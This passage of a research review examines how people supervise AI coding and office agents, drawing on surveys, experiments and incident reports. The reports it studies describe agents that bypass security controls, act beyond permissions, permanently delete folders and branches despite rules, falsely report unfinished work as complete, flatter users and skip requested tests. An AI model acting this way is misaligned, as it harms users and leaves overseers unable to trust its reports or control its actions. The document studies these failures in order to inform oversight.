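People post about what annoys or surprises them, so Mittal and colleagues didn't treat these shares as a measure of how common each failure is. They instead surveyed 73 experienced users in July and August 2026. Each user read short scenarios about five of the categories and reported whether they had experienced each type of failure. They then used five-point scales to rate how serious and how easy to notice it was, and how likely they were to delegate similar tasks afterwards. Each category received 14 to 17 sets of ratings.

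The most common failures were social. Fifteen of 17 participants had seen an agent defer to a user who was wrong, and 13 of 16 had seen one flatter or apologize excessively. Only one of 14 had experienced an agent exposing information. The ranking of failures by how many participants had experienced them had almost no correlation with how often each failure appeared on Reddit.

Participants remembered few failures until the scenarios reminded them. At the start of the survey, only 36 of the 73 described a specific delegation failure when asked for one, and nobody mentioned flattery. A user's trust may therefore rest on a few memorable incidents, which may not be typical of the agent's mistakes.

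Participants tended to rate more serious categories of failure as harder to notice (rank correlation −0.61, where −1 would mean the two rankings were exact opposites). They rated bypassing security controls, acting without needed approval and misreporting completed work as more severe and less noticeable than average. Users may therefore not lower their trust after the failures that most justify it, because they don't know those failures happened.

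Mittal and colleagues suggest that failures seem worse when users can see less of what the agent is doing. The correlation between how serious a failure seems and how hard it is to notice may also come partly from who did the rating. Participants who had never experienced a failure rated it as both more serious and harder to notice, and rarer categories had more ratings from such participants.

### Why experienced failures seem less serious

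Participants supplied 365 sets of ratings, 187 of them for failures they had experienced. The other ratings differed from these as follows:

| | Severity | Ease of noticing | Willingness to delegate again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not experienced, but plausible | +0.60 | −0.48 | −0.87 |
| Not experienced, and considered implausible | +0.84 | −0.34 | −0.98 |

All the differences except the −0.34 are statistically significant. People who had experienced a failure found it less serious and were more willing to delegate again. This seems to contradict the experiments on algorithm aversion, but there are several possible explanations.

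Experienced users may have learned workarounds. They more often proposed changing the agent's instructions or checking its work by hand, while people imagining a failure more often proposed restricting its permissions. After one participant threw away an agent's changes and made the intended fix himself, he began stating the limits of each task and reading every change before saving it. He rated the failure as slightly serious and was somewhat likely to delegate again. If these habits make the next failure easier to contain, his continued trust may be well calibrated, but they also add to his supervision burden.

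Users may also get used to failures without becoming better at handling them. Discarding and redoing work takes the same time whether or not the user considers the failure serious. In the Reddit data, the share of reports about adherence failures fell from 31% to 21% over the period, although Tang and colleagues found that broken constraints made up a growing share of failures in coding logs. People may have stopped complaining about failures they had come to expect, but Mittal and colleagues instead suggest that models have become better at following instructions.

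The sample could also explain the pattern. The researchers recruited people who already delegated to agents, most of them about once a day or more, so the sample left out anyone who had given up on agents after a bad failure. Suppose 100 people experience a failure. Eighty rate its severity at 2 and keep using agents, while 20 rate it at 5 and stop. The average for all 100 is 2.6, but a survey of those who remain gives 2.0. The 0.6 difference is as large as the one in the table.

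Finally, the two groups rated different events. Experienced users rated their own most recent incident, and the others imagined the failure happening to them. Someone remembering one unwanted edit may be thinking of something much milder than someone who has just read about an agent deleting a company's live data. Mittal and colleagues also cite research on risky choices in which people gave a risk more weight when they had read about it than when they had experienced it.

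The ratings alone can't separate these explanations. It would help to follow the same users from their first failure, including those who quit, and record how long they spend on each later failure. A useful workaround should reduce that time, whereas habituation would change only how people feel about it. The same uncertainty applies to the rising use of auto-approve among experienced Claude Code users.

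### False reports and exceeded permissions

When an agent makes a plain error, the user learns something about its ability at one kind of task. A false report of success also gives her less reason to trust the reports she uses to judge its other work. Suppose an agent completes 20 jobs a week, four of them with faults, and each review takes 10 minutes. If the agent's reports identify every faulty job, the user needs to review only those four, which takes 40 minutes. If she can't rely on the reports, she has to review all 20, which takes 200 minutes, even though the number of faults is the same.

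When an agent exceeds its permissions, checking the finished work may be too late, because the agent may have already deleted files or sent a message. The user may also have to look for changes outside the task she assigned. Pochampally and colleagues connect this kind of failure to an older distinction between trust in someone's ability and trust in their integrity, since an agent can do good work and still ignore its permissions.

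The ratings that Mittal and colleagues collected support part of this argument:

| Failure | Average severity (1–5) |
|---|---|
| Bypassing security controls | 4.24 |
| Exposure of information | 4.14 |
| Stopping before the task is finished | 2.35 |
| Asking for unnecessary confirmation | 1.93 |
| Misstating which tools it has | 1.83 |

After an agent bypassed security controls, users' willingness to delegate similar tasks averaged 2.14, about 0.9 points lower than after the other failures. After misrepresentation, users tended to plan more checking by hand, as expected from the argument about false reports.

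But a false statement doesn't always seem serious. Misstating the available tools received the lowest severity rating in the table, perhaps because users usually notice the error and lose little. Stopping early was also among the mildest categories, even though in one of its scenarios an agent said a migration was finished when several main features were missing. How much a false report damages trust probably depends on whether the user can easily find out that it's false and what happens if she doesn't.

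The survey can't show that either kind of failure is worse than a plain error, because Mittal and colleagues excluded plain errors from the taxonomy. A fair test would give users the same faulty result with an honest report in one case and a false report in the other, then compare how they supervise the next task. The answer matters for coding agents because inaccurate self-reports made up more than a fifth of the failures that Tang and colleagues found.

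### Delegation regret

Trust can also fall when the agent does good work. In July 2026, Pochampally and colleagues reported an experiment with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages. Twenty computer science students used it for five tasks in a single session of about 45 minutes, and rated each task from 1 to 5:

| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask before acting | Supervision required |
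|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 | 2.05 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 | 2.60 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 | 2.10 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 | 2.15 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 | 2.35 |

The agent sent the email without showing it to the student first, and all 20 students objected, though many thought the email itself was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction delegation regret. The user accepts that the agent did the work competently but regrets that it acted without her approval.

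High stakes alone don't explain the reaction to the email. A student could lose marks by submitting the wrong version of an assignment, yet students trusted the agent on that task about as much as on the low-stakes ones. The agent only identified the file, and the student could check it before submitting. The email had already reached another person and couldn't be recalled. Students also disliked smaller unannounced actions. Eight were surprised that the agent had saved the schedule as a file without telling them.

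The students wanted a confirmation at one particular moment more than closer supervision throughout. They had a much stronger wish to be asked about the email than about any other task, but their ratings of how much supervision each task required didn't differ significantly. With only 20 participants, the study could have missed a moderate difference in those ratings.

The evidence for regret without error is tentative. The email task also had the lowest success rating, so poor work may explain some of the lost trust. The agent arguably had permission to send the email, since the task was to write and send one. One student admitted telling it to send the message but still expected a chance to review it. The email task also differed from the submission check in several ways, so the experiment can't show whether irreversibility, the outside recipient or something else caused the reaction.

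The study doesn't test repeated failures either. Students used the agent once, with invented documents and a test email account, and the researchers didn't observe whether they delegated another email later. In the final survey, nobody refused to use the agent again, but nine of the 20 said they would limit it to low-risk personal tasks. This fits the idea that people adjust their trust to the task, and would be a sensible response to an agent that sends messages without a preview.

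### What people change after losing control

Users of real projects face larger consequences. In *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, Yan (2026) examined problems that people had reported publicly to the projects behind Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. Yan's search found 1,161 candidate reports, of which Yan screened 106 and reconstructed 30 episodes. In each episode, an agent crossed a limit the user was relying on, or attempts to stop it or recover from its actions failed.

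| What went wrong | Episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The user couldn't see what a control covered | 17 | Safety rules in a subfolder loaded only when the agent opened files with one particular tool |
| The user relied on a written instruction as if the software enforced it | 5 | The agent deleted thousands of current notes although the user had asked to see a list first |
| The user didn't know that the agent or tool could do something | 5 | The user's sign-in email address ended up in saved project records |
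| A control failed to work | 3 | The agent deleted a branch of the project although the user had set rules against it and the tool listed them as active |

In most of these episodes, users placed too much trust in the controls around the agent. The person with the subfolder rules could have judged the model's abilities perfectly and still been wrong about the risk. An agent's past behaviour can mislead people too. In one session, an agent first moved files to the trash, where the user could have recovered them. Later, when another move failed, it permanently deleted five project folders.

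In 16 of the 30 episodes, people noticed the problem only after it had caused damage, and in none did they notice before the action began. This is partly a selection effect, because a user who stops a dangerous command before it runs usually has no incident to report. Noticing the problem didn't always let people contain it. Interventions did so fully in six episodes and partly in eight. One user typed "STOP" when an agent began making unrequested edits. The agent stopped editing, then ran a command to undo its changes without checking whether this would destroy unsaved work.

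In the reports that describe what people did next, most stopped relying on the agent to follow rules and turned to safeguards they could inspect. One person added a program that checks every file change by the agent's helpers before it is made. Others moved their rules to a place where the agent would always load them, or switched off a feature whose effects they couldn't predict. Such safeguards can let people keep delegating while trusting the agent less, but they take time to set up.

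Yan chose well-documented cases and coded all of them alone, so the counts don't show how common these problems are. Most of the reports also end with the workaround, so it's unclear whether people kept up their new habits or regained their trust.

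## Adoption, and who does the supervising

Developers distrust AI tools and complain about correcting them, but use them more every year. A heavy supervision burden hasn't stopped people from adopting agents, although it may affect which tasks they delegate. Part of the burden also falls on people who never chose to delegate, such as a colleague who has to review the result.

### Rising use among developers

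Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys developers every year. The share using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026). It reached 83% in 2026, according to Ardan Labs' *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026). Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 73% of respondents who used coding assistants or agents did so daily.

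The trend is clearer than the exact figures. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that the survey question changed in 2026 and that respondents choose to take part, mostly after seeing the survey on Stack Overflow's site, blog or email list. Many developers now visit the site less for simple questions, so the survey may miss some of the heaviest AI users.

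Agents have spread quickly. In Stack Overflow's (2025) survey, 31% of respondents used AI agents at work and 14% used them daily. The developer blogger paddo (2026), in *The Half-Life of Knowing How*, cites a finding by the software company JetBrains that 68% of professional developers now run agents daily. The surveys reached different people, so the size of the increase is uncertain. Anthropic reports that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with coding agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025, and that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. Neither figure measures how much of that activity people watched or checked.

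### Trust and "almost right" answers

In 2025, 46% of respondents distrusted the accuracy of AI tools and 33% trusted it. The 2026 survey offered different answers, and Stack Overflow (2026) received 14,304 responses to the question:

| When respondents trust AI output at work | Share |
|---|---|
| When they can easily verify it | 48.0% |
| For many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
| For low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
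| Not for most tasks | 12.3% |
| For many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |

Much of the increase in trust that Stack Overflow reports, from 31% to 87%, probably comes from the survey's new answer options. The 87% includes people who trust AI only for low-risk tasks, and some of them might have chosen "somewhat distrust" a year earlier. Only 23% trust AI for many tasks.

The largest group of developers trusts AI output when it is easy to verify. In terms of the break-even rule, they are willing to delegate when the review time r is small, so they can use agents every day without believing the agents are reliable.

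When the 2025 survey asked about frustrations, 66% of respondents said they had encountered solutions that were "almost right, but not quite", and 45% said that debugging AI-generated code took more time. An almost-right solution can be worse than an obvious failure, because the developer has to find the fault before deciding whether to repair the work or start again. But the question didn't measure how often people encountered the problem, so someone who met it once counts the same as someone who meets it every hour. About 70% of agent users in the same survey agreed that agents had reduced the time they spent on specific tasks.

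People who use AI more also trust it more. Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) reports that 49% of daily users trusted AI in 2025, compared with 30% of weekly users. Daily users may have learned which tasks suit AI, or people who trusted it from the start may have become daily users.

Developers who distrust AI-generated code don't always check it. In Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026), which covered more than 1,100 developers, 96% didn't fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48% said they always checked it before saving it to the project. Sonar sells tools that check code, so it benefits from a large gap between the two figures. Full trust is also a high standard, since few careful developers would fully trust a colleague's code either.

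### Botsitting in office work

The most detailed survey of office workers comes from Glean, which sells an AI platform to companies. *The Work AI Index 2026* (Hinds, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 6,000 full-time workers who do most of their work on a computer. Half were in the United States, a quarter in the United Kingdom and a quarter in Australia. They answered in December 2025 and January 2026.

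The report calls the labour of making AI usable "botsitting". This includes most of what supervision burden means for agents, but the survey covered all kinds of AI tools. Workers estimated that it took 6.4 hours a week:

| Activity | Hours per week |
|---|---|
| Giving the AI context | 2.3 |
| Supervising its output | 2.2 |
| Debugging | 1.7 |
| Other, including cleanup and switching tools | 0.2 |

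Workers spent 37% of their time with AI on botsitting, 36% on producing work with it, and 27% on learning the tools and building agents. These shares imply a total of about 17 hours a week.

Workers also said that automation saved them about 11 hours a week, and the report suggests that botsitting consumes these savings. It doesn't if workers had already subtracted the time they spent on AI, because they were then still 11 hours ahead. If they instead meant the manual work that AI replaced, they spent 17 hours on AI to avoid 11 hours of manual work. Even that wouldn't prove they lost time, because some of the 17 hours probably went into work beyond what automation replaced.

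Self-reported hours are weak evidence. Developers in METR's first trial believed that AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down, and Glean's respondents had to divide a whole week between activities that overlap. Senior people, technology workers and AI users also make up a larger share of Glean's sample than of the general workforce, although Hinds and colleagues say the main findings hold after adjusting for such differences.

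The sponsor, Glean, also has an interest in the results. The report blames much of the burden on AI tools that lack a company's internal information and on workers having to switch between several tools. Companies that buy Glean's single platform would hope to solve both problems. Glean's press release for the report, *Workers say AI saves 11 hours a week*, presents missing context as the main reason the gains disappear.

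One result is harder to attribute to the sponsor's interest. Workers who reported gains in both productivity and quality spent 40% of their AI time on botsitting, compared with 33% for those who reported the least benefit. Careful checking may help make AI useful to them, or they may use it for harder work that needs more checking.

Cawley's *Workers are spending more time correcting AI-generated content than doing actual work* (2026), an October article on the news site TechRadar, makes a much stronger claim in its title. Taken literally, it would mean that workers spend more than half of the working week on corrections. Glean's respondents reported 6.4 hours, including time spent preparing context as well as correcting output. Their answers would support only the narrower claim that supervising AI takes about as long as producing work with it.

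### Why people keep using agents

An agent may be useful for only some tasks. Suppose it would save a developer 40 minutes on each of four tasks but add 30 minutes to each of six others. Delegating all ten would add 20 minutes to her work, while delegating only the first four would save 160. She could therefore use the agent every day even though it is bad at most of her work.

Survey answers fit this explanation well. In the 2026 Stack Overflow survey, 67% of developers used AI to write code in areas they knew and 61% used it for debugging, but only 20% used it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems. According to Ardan Labs, about 75% found AI useful for implementation and 35% for communication. Ardan Labs suggests that developers can compile and test code, but need to know the organisation and its people to judge a message.

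Anthropic (2025) found similar habits when it surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. They tended to delegate work that was easy to check, self-contained or unimportant enough that code quality didn't matter much. One said they probably wouldn't use Claude for a task they expected to take less than ten minutes. Another described a "cold start problem", in which explaining to Claude how a team's code works takes longer than doing the job.

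Agents also do work that people would otherwise leave undone. The Anthropic staff estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work was of this kind, including interactive dashboards, extra documentation and small repairs. The usual comparison with manual time is misleading for such work. If a dashboard would take eight hours to build by hand and takes one hour to supervise, the user hasn't saved seven hours, because she would never have built it. The delegation was worthwhile if the dashboard is worth more to her than the hour she spent supervising.

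Estimates of time saved can overstate the benefit when agents do work that nobody would have done by hand. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used a language model to read records of agent sessions and estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful output. The estimates left out failed tasks, abandoned requests and the work of setting up agents, which exists only because of AI. But a dashboard that would take an engineer eight hours to build would still count as eight hours, unless the estimate also considered whether anyone would have built it by hand.

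New work explains only part of the rise in use, because staff estimated that they would have done the other 73% of their Claude-assisted work anyway. They may prefer supervising some of that work to doing it, even when the agent saves them no time, because it takes over the dull part. On average, staff said they wouldn't have enjoyed doing 44% of their Claude-assisted tasks themselves. Similarly, The Decoder's *Claude Cowork's biggest use case is the mundane office work* reports, from Anthropic's data, that people use Cowork, the company's agent for office work, most for routine jobs that nobody wants to own.

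Running several agents at once could make a heavy supervision burden per task acceptable, since the user can supervise one while the others work. Running several at once is now common at Anthropic. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, agents that employees directed interactively worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. At that ratio, an employee who did nothing but supervise could spend ten minutes on each hour of agent work.

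Adding agents brings limited gains, as the fan-out formula predicts. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) writes in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that 80% of delays in Claude sessions at the company came from agents waiting for a person. Neely (2026) objects in *Human oversight wears out the overseer (Marek Kowalkiewicz)* that a measure based on elapsed time also counts the hours after an employee has gone home for the night. The 80% therefore overstates how often a busy supervisor holds up the work. Parallel agents could plausibly explain heavy use at a company like Anthropic, but not the behaviour of people who use one agent at a time.

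Employers may also press staff to use AI whether or not it helps, a practice that Hinds and colleagues criticise. Pressure probably accounts for some use, but other answers in their survey suggest that many people want the tools. In that survey, 57% wanted AI to automate more of their job than they expected it to, and 38% used tools their employer hadn't approved, which someone using AI only to satisfy a manager would have little reason to do. In the 2026 Stack Overflow survey, daily users were more positive about AI than respondents as a whole (71% compared with 62%). Some developers refused to join METR's second trial because they didn't want to work without AI.

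Finally, people may keep using AI because they overestimate the time it saves them, as METR's first trial shows they can. But a survey by Atlassian, which sells software to development teams, suggests that use can grow without a belief in very large savings. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) reports that the share of developers who said AI saved them at least ten hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year. Only 28% noticed clearly less friction in their work than before AI.

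The fall could have happened without the tools becoming less useful. Developers who have used AI for two years may be comparing this year's work with last year's, which was also AI-assisted, and the later survey may have reached more reluctant users. Someone who saves five hours a week has a good reason to keep using the tools, so mistaken beliefs aren't needed to explain why adoption as a whole has grown. Such beliefs are still a plausible reason why people delegate particular tasks when doing so isn't worthwhile.

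### Work that moves to other people

The person who delegates a task doesn't always do all the supervising. If she skips the review, she keeps the time she saved, and whoever receives the work has to find the faults.

Researchers at Stanford and BetterUp, a company that sells workplace coaching, call one form of this "workslop", which they define as AI-generated work that looks good but lacks the substance to move a task forward (quoted in Hinds et al.). The recipient may have to work out what the sender intended, check the facts and redo part of the task.

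In the Glean survey, 41% of workers said they sometimes delivered AI-generated work that they couldn't explain, and 12% said they had delivered output they believed was wrong. The report's headline figure of 69% also includes people who used unapproved tools or blamed AI for their own mistakes, and those people may have checked their work thoroughly.

The survey suggests that colleagues lose surprisingly little time. Cleaning up other people's AI-generated work falls in the "other" category, which also covers switching tools and took 0.2 hours, or 12 minutes, a week in total. The true figure could be higher, because recipients don't always know that AI produced the work they are fixing. The work may also be unevenly distributed. If one worker in 20 did all the cleanup, each would spend up to four hours a week on it.

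Managers may do a larger share of the supervision. According to InfoQ, engineering leaders in the Atlassian survey reported spending more time managing and correcting AI output than developers did. Some of that output may come from the leaders' own agents, so the result is only suggestive. It fits an arrangement in which junior staff produce more and senior staff answer for the quality.

The best evidence of a shift concerns code reviewers. In Chen and Stratton's study of 718 firms, reviews took longer after firms adopted agents. paddo cites a far larger increase in review time, 441.5%. But "review time" can mean either the hours a reviewer spends reading or the days a change waits in a queue, and only the reading is part of the supervision burden.

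Agent users report mostly individual benefits. In the 2025 Stack Overflow survey, 69% of agent users agreed that agents had increased their productivity, but only 17% agreed that agents had improved collaboration in their team, and 42% disagreed.

Maintainers of open-source projects, who decide which outside contributions to accept, are in a weaker position than company reviewers because they don't choose who sends them work, and the sender may never return to fix it. Suppose a maintainer needs 30 minutes to review each contribution and could write an acceptable version in two hours. Reviewing saves time only if more than a quarter of the contributions are acceptable. If one in ten is, the maintainer spends five hours reviewing for each acceptable contribution, which would have taken two hours to write.

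A contributor who had to write each change by hand would send only a few. With an agent, she might spend five minutes on each, so even a one-in-ten chance of acceptance could seem worthwhile. Her burden almost disappears, but every contributor who reasons this way adds to the maintainer's. A project can protect itself by requiring tests or refusing changes from strangers, but it may also lose useful contributions.

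### Anthropic's staff, 2025 to 2026

Anthropic has studied its own employees twice, which gives a rare view of how supervision changes over time. In the August 2025 survey, staff said they used Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier, and estimated that it made them 50% more productive. Yet more than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0 to 20% of their work. Anthropic notes that respondents may have understood this phrase differently, some counting only tasks that needed no checking and others including tasks that needed light review.

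They reported spending slightly less time overall on most types of task, but some said they spent significantly more when they used Claude, because they had to debug and clean up its code and understand code they hadn't written. Others used the extra time to test more thoroughly or to do tasks they would previously have abandoned, so taking longer wasn't always a worse result.

Wilmers and colleagues describe a company with many more agents in October 2026. Even employees in non-technical jobs would need half of the working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees therefore turned to what Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work", such as building tools that show what the agents are doing and monitoring chains of automated work. Hiring managers also placed more weight on judgment and autonomy, and less on the ability to do technical work.

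According to Neely, the share of agent sessions devoted to meta-work rose from 10% to 22% in six months. His definition of meta-work includes the management of other agents, standing instructions, monitors and checks on output. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), which summarises a Guardian article, describes the 22% as the share of employees' time spent managing agents and compares it with a year earlier.

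A share of sessions isn't the same as a share of human time. Suppose an employee's agents run 100 sessions a month, 10 of them for meta-work, and six months later they run 300, 66 of them for meta-work. Meta-work sessions have increased more than sixfold, but the employee's supervision time could have risen or fallen. The sessions may be saving her hours of reading if the agents in them check other agents' output, but they add to her burden if she uses them to find out why her other agents went wrong.

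The two studies therefore show a change in the form of supervision, from checking individual results towards managing a system that produces more than anyone can read. They don't show that supervision takes a growing share of each employee's day. Output per person rose over the same period. 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026), a Chinese news account of the report, reports that engineers' code contributions grew fivefold in six months. Wilmers and colleagues found that the same employees produced more as they adopted new AI tools, so the gains don't come only from hiring more productive people. But counts of code, sales and contracts measure volume, and a fivefold increase in code also gives reviewers far more to check.

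Supervision may also have spread into conversations between people. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the median employee spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier, but the company was also growing rapidly, and growth alone tends to increase meetings.

Anthropic is an unusual case because its staff have early access to its models and know them well, and because it sells the agents it is studying. Researchers quoted by the Guardian questioned the motives and framing of the 2026 report, which came out shortly before an expected stock market listing, as Bot Mutiny notes. Anthropic's commercial interest makes the productivity claims less persuasive, but the admission that employees can't read all the output is more credible because it is a less obvious selling point.

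### Cutting back on agents

Organisations rarely report withdrawing an agent because supervising it took too much time. But most don't record that time, so the lack of reports is poor evidence that agents need little supervision. Hinds and colleagues describe botsitting as untracked and unbudgeted. If a firm pays $50 a month for an AI licence and $40 an hour for a worker's time, 6.4 hours of botsitting a week costs it about $1,100 a month. Its accounts list the licence as an AI cost and the hours as ordinary wages, so the firm could cancel a tool over its price without noticing the larger expense.

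People more often restrict an agent to certain tasks than give it up. In the 2025 Stack Overflow survey, 76% of those who answered a question about future use did not plan to use AI for deploying and monitoring software, and 69% did not plan to use it for project planning. In the Glean survey, workers who reported the greatest benefits were 18% more likely to deliberately avoid AI for some tasks than workers who reported the smallest benefits. Anthropic's engineers kept most design decisions for themselves in 2025, though they expected this to change as models improved.

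These limits are consistent with people avoiding tasks that take too much supervision, but risk could produce the same pattern. A fault in a live system can harm customers before anyone can review it, so a developer may do that work herself even if checking the agent would take only a minute.

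## When an agent should ask, and how checking can be made cheaper

An agent that asks about an unclear choice takes a little of the user's time straight away. If it guesses wrong instead, the user may have to find the mistake, write a correction and review the work again.

### Asking or guessing

Suppose the web shop's agent can't tell which email service the developer wants. Answering a question would take her 2 minutes, and putting a wrong guess right would take her 20. Asking saves time when:

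chance of a wrong guess × 20 minutes > 2 minutes

The agent should therefore ask when its chance of guessing wrong is above 10%. At 30%, guessing wastes an average of 6 minutes of the developer's time and a question takes 2, so asking saves her 4. At 5%, guessing wastes only 1 minute on average, so asking takes longer than it saves. The calculation works like Horvitz's thresholds for LookOut, but uses minutes instead of utilities.

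The 10% threshold assumes that her answer prevents the mistake. If it prevents only half of such mistakes, perhaps because the question is badly worded, the threshold rises to 20%. The agent may also have a third option, which is to search the project. Here it could have found the existing email service without taking any of her time. Questions are most useful when the project doesn't contain the answer. One of the ten software practitioners interviewed for *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) said that some constraints existed only "in someone's head".

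Several small doubts can together justify a question even if none would alone. Suppose the agent faces five separate choices and has a 5% chance of getting each one wrong. If it guesses, the developer loses an expected 1 minute per choice, or 5 minutes in total. If she can answer all five in one message that takes her 4 minutes, asking is slightly better.

The threshold for asking should be lower when an action is irreversible. If a wrong guess would delete order records that take ten hours to rebuild, the agent should ask when the chance of a mistake is above one in 300. If the agent copies the records first, so that the user can restore them in 20 minutes, the threshold rises to one in ten.

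When the user is away, a question can hold up the work for hours. Suppose the delay sets the developer back the equivalent of 30 minutes, so that she loses 32 minutes in all if the agent asks. A wrong choice of email service would set her back only 20 minutes, so the agent should make its best guess, record the choice in its report and carry on. For the deletion, asking is now worthwhile only if the agent's chance of being wrong is above about 5%. If that chance is 10%, the agent should leave the records alone until she returns and work on something else.

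This depends on the agent estimating fairly well how likely it is to be wrong. An agent that puts its chance of error at 5% when it is really 30% will not ask, and its user loses an average of 4 minutes each time. Felder and colleagues cite research in which language models asked fewer clarifying questions than people do and often left gaps in their instructions unresolved.

### Fixed rules and judgement

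A company can give its model fixed rules about when to ask, or train it to judge each case. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which Anthropic uses to train its general-access models, relies mostly on judgement. *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic's announcement of the document, argues that a model needs to understand why it should behave in certain ways to act well in new situations. It also acknowledges that specific rules can make a model's actions more predictable, and the constitution keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases.

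The ask-or-guess calculation supports a similar division between judgement and rules. No list of rules can cover every unclear request, so the agent has to judge whether its doubt about an email service is worth two minutes of the developer's time. For deletions, a rule such as "always ask first" is safer, because the agent would otherwise have to recognise a risk as small as one in 300. With a rule, the user also knows in advance what the agent will do.

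The constitution generally puts not undermining appropriate human oversight ahead of being helpful when the two conflict. An agent that follows this order shouldn't bypass an approval prompt to finish sooner.

### When users should confirm intermediate steps

An agent can also pause to let the user check its work so far. Zhou and colleagues found that seven of the eight people they watched disliked checking only at the end. They then built a model that schedules these pauses to make the whole task as short as possible.

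The model assumes that each step has a known chance of success, that one error spoils everything after it, and that the user always recognises a wrong result. She then inspects the steps one by one from the last point she confirmed, until she finds the first error. If she last confirmed step i, the expected time with the next check after step j is:

T(i, j) = C + P(no error) × T(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [D(m) + F + R(m, j) + T(m − 1)]

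The sum covers every step m from i + 1 to j. The other terms are:

- C, the time to check the result after step j
- D(m), the time to inspect the steps from i + 1 to m
- F, the time to explain the correction
- R(m, j), the time the agent needs to redo steps m to j
- T(j), the shortest expected time still needed once step j is confirmed

The program starts at the end of the task and works backwards, finding the best next check for each step.

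An early check helps most with early errors. Suppose a task has ten steps of 20 seconds each, and the agent makes a mistake in step 2. If the user checks only at the end, the agent redoes nine steps, which takes 180 seconds. If she also checks after step 5, it redoes four steps, which takes 80 seconds. If the mistake comes in step 9, the agent redoes two steps either way, and the extra check only adds time.

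Zhou and colleagues tested the model with 48 people from a university community, who supervised simulated agents as they filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did every kind of task twice, once with the model's checks and once with a single check at the end. With the model's checks, average completion time fell by 13.54%, from 265 seconds to 229. It fell by about 29% for tasks with early errors and 2% for those with errors in the middle, but rose by 4.5% for those with late errors. Thirty-nine participants preferred the intermediate checks and seven preferred to check at the end.

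Most of the time saved was time the agent spent working. On average, participants spent 32 seconds of each task confirming results and 22 seconds looking for errors, and the agent worked for the other 196. The intermediate checks cut the time spent looking for errors by 17%, or about 4 seconds, but participants spent more time confirming results, so their active time may not have fallen at all. A user who does other work while the agent runs would also have to return to the agent more often, which could easily take longer than the 36 seconds saved.

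The comparison also favoured intermediate checks because the agent made an error in every task it covered. At the success rates the researchers assumed, about a third of runs would contain no error, and an extra check in those runs only adds time. Agents that make fewer mistakes need fewer checks. The model counts only time, so it doesn't account for irreversible actions. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions should always require confirmation before high-stakes actions, whatever the agent's estimated accuracy.

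### Agreeing on a plan with Waypoint

The earliest useful check comes before the agent has changed anything. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex have a plan mode, in which the agent studies the project and writes a plan for the user to approve. But six of the ten practitioners Felder and colleagues interviewed said they skimmed the plans or limited the time they spent on them, and five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand.

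Felder and colleagues built Waypoint to make plans easier to question. The agent must list its assumptions with the evidence for each, explain its main decisions, state what it could not inspect, and define tests for the finished work. The developer can comment on any part of the plan, reject an assumption, or add a test. The agent starts coding only after the developer accepts the plan.

Sixteen developers planned one feature for a bookmark manager with Waypoint and another with the ordinary plan mode. The period from first seeing a plan to accepting it averaged 18.0 minutes with Waypoint and 8.2 without, including the time the agent took to revise the plan. Participants used the extra time to make more requests, and the requests concerned different things:

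| What participants' requests concerned | Ordinary plan mode | Waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| Tests, acceptance criteria or evidence | 6 | 20 |
| What the software should do | 7 | 15 |
| How the plan was presented | 12 | 7 |
| All requests and comments | 54 | 83 |

Participants reported more control with Waypoint (4.13 out of 5, compared with 3.25) and were more willing to let the agent carry out the plan. Their workload ratings didn't differ significantly, and they scored no better on a short quiz that tested their understanding of the project and the plan.

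Agents then carried out all 32 plans without help. Of the requests that the researchers could trace, agents followed 31 of 33 with Waypoint and 11 of 18 with the ordinary plan mode. The requests differed between the two groups, so the rates are not strictly comparable. Six of the seven requests that agents ignored in the ordinary mode concerned testing, final checks or working in small stages, and the user couldn't easily have told from the finished feature that agents had skipped them.

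Waypoint saves time only if it prevents enough corrections. At the web shop, a correction and the review that follows take the developer 15 minutes. If the whole 9.8-minute difference were her own time, Waypoint would have to prevent about two corrections for every three tasks to make up for it. The experiment can't show whether it does, because participants never reviewed the finished code. Planning may not have been necessary to meet the basic requirements for features of this size, since 16 further runs without a plan passed the same tests. Participants saw Waypoint as more useful for large or risky changes, and one would have used the ordinary mode for a small bug fix.

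### Adjusting autonomy with Hedwig

Once work begins, the user has to decide which actions need her approval. In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents, 11 of whom wanted the agent to check in at key milestones. A fixed setting can't easily provide this, because a change that is unimportant in one project may be risky in another.

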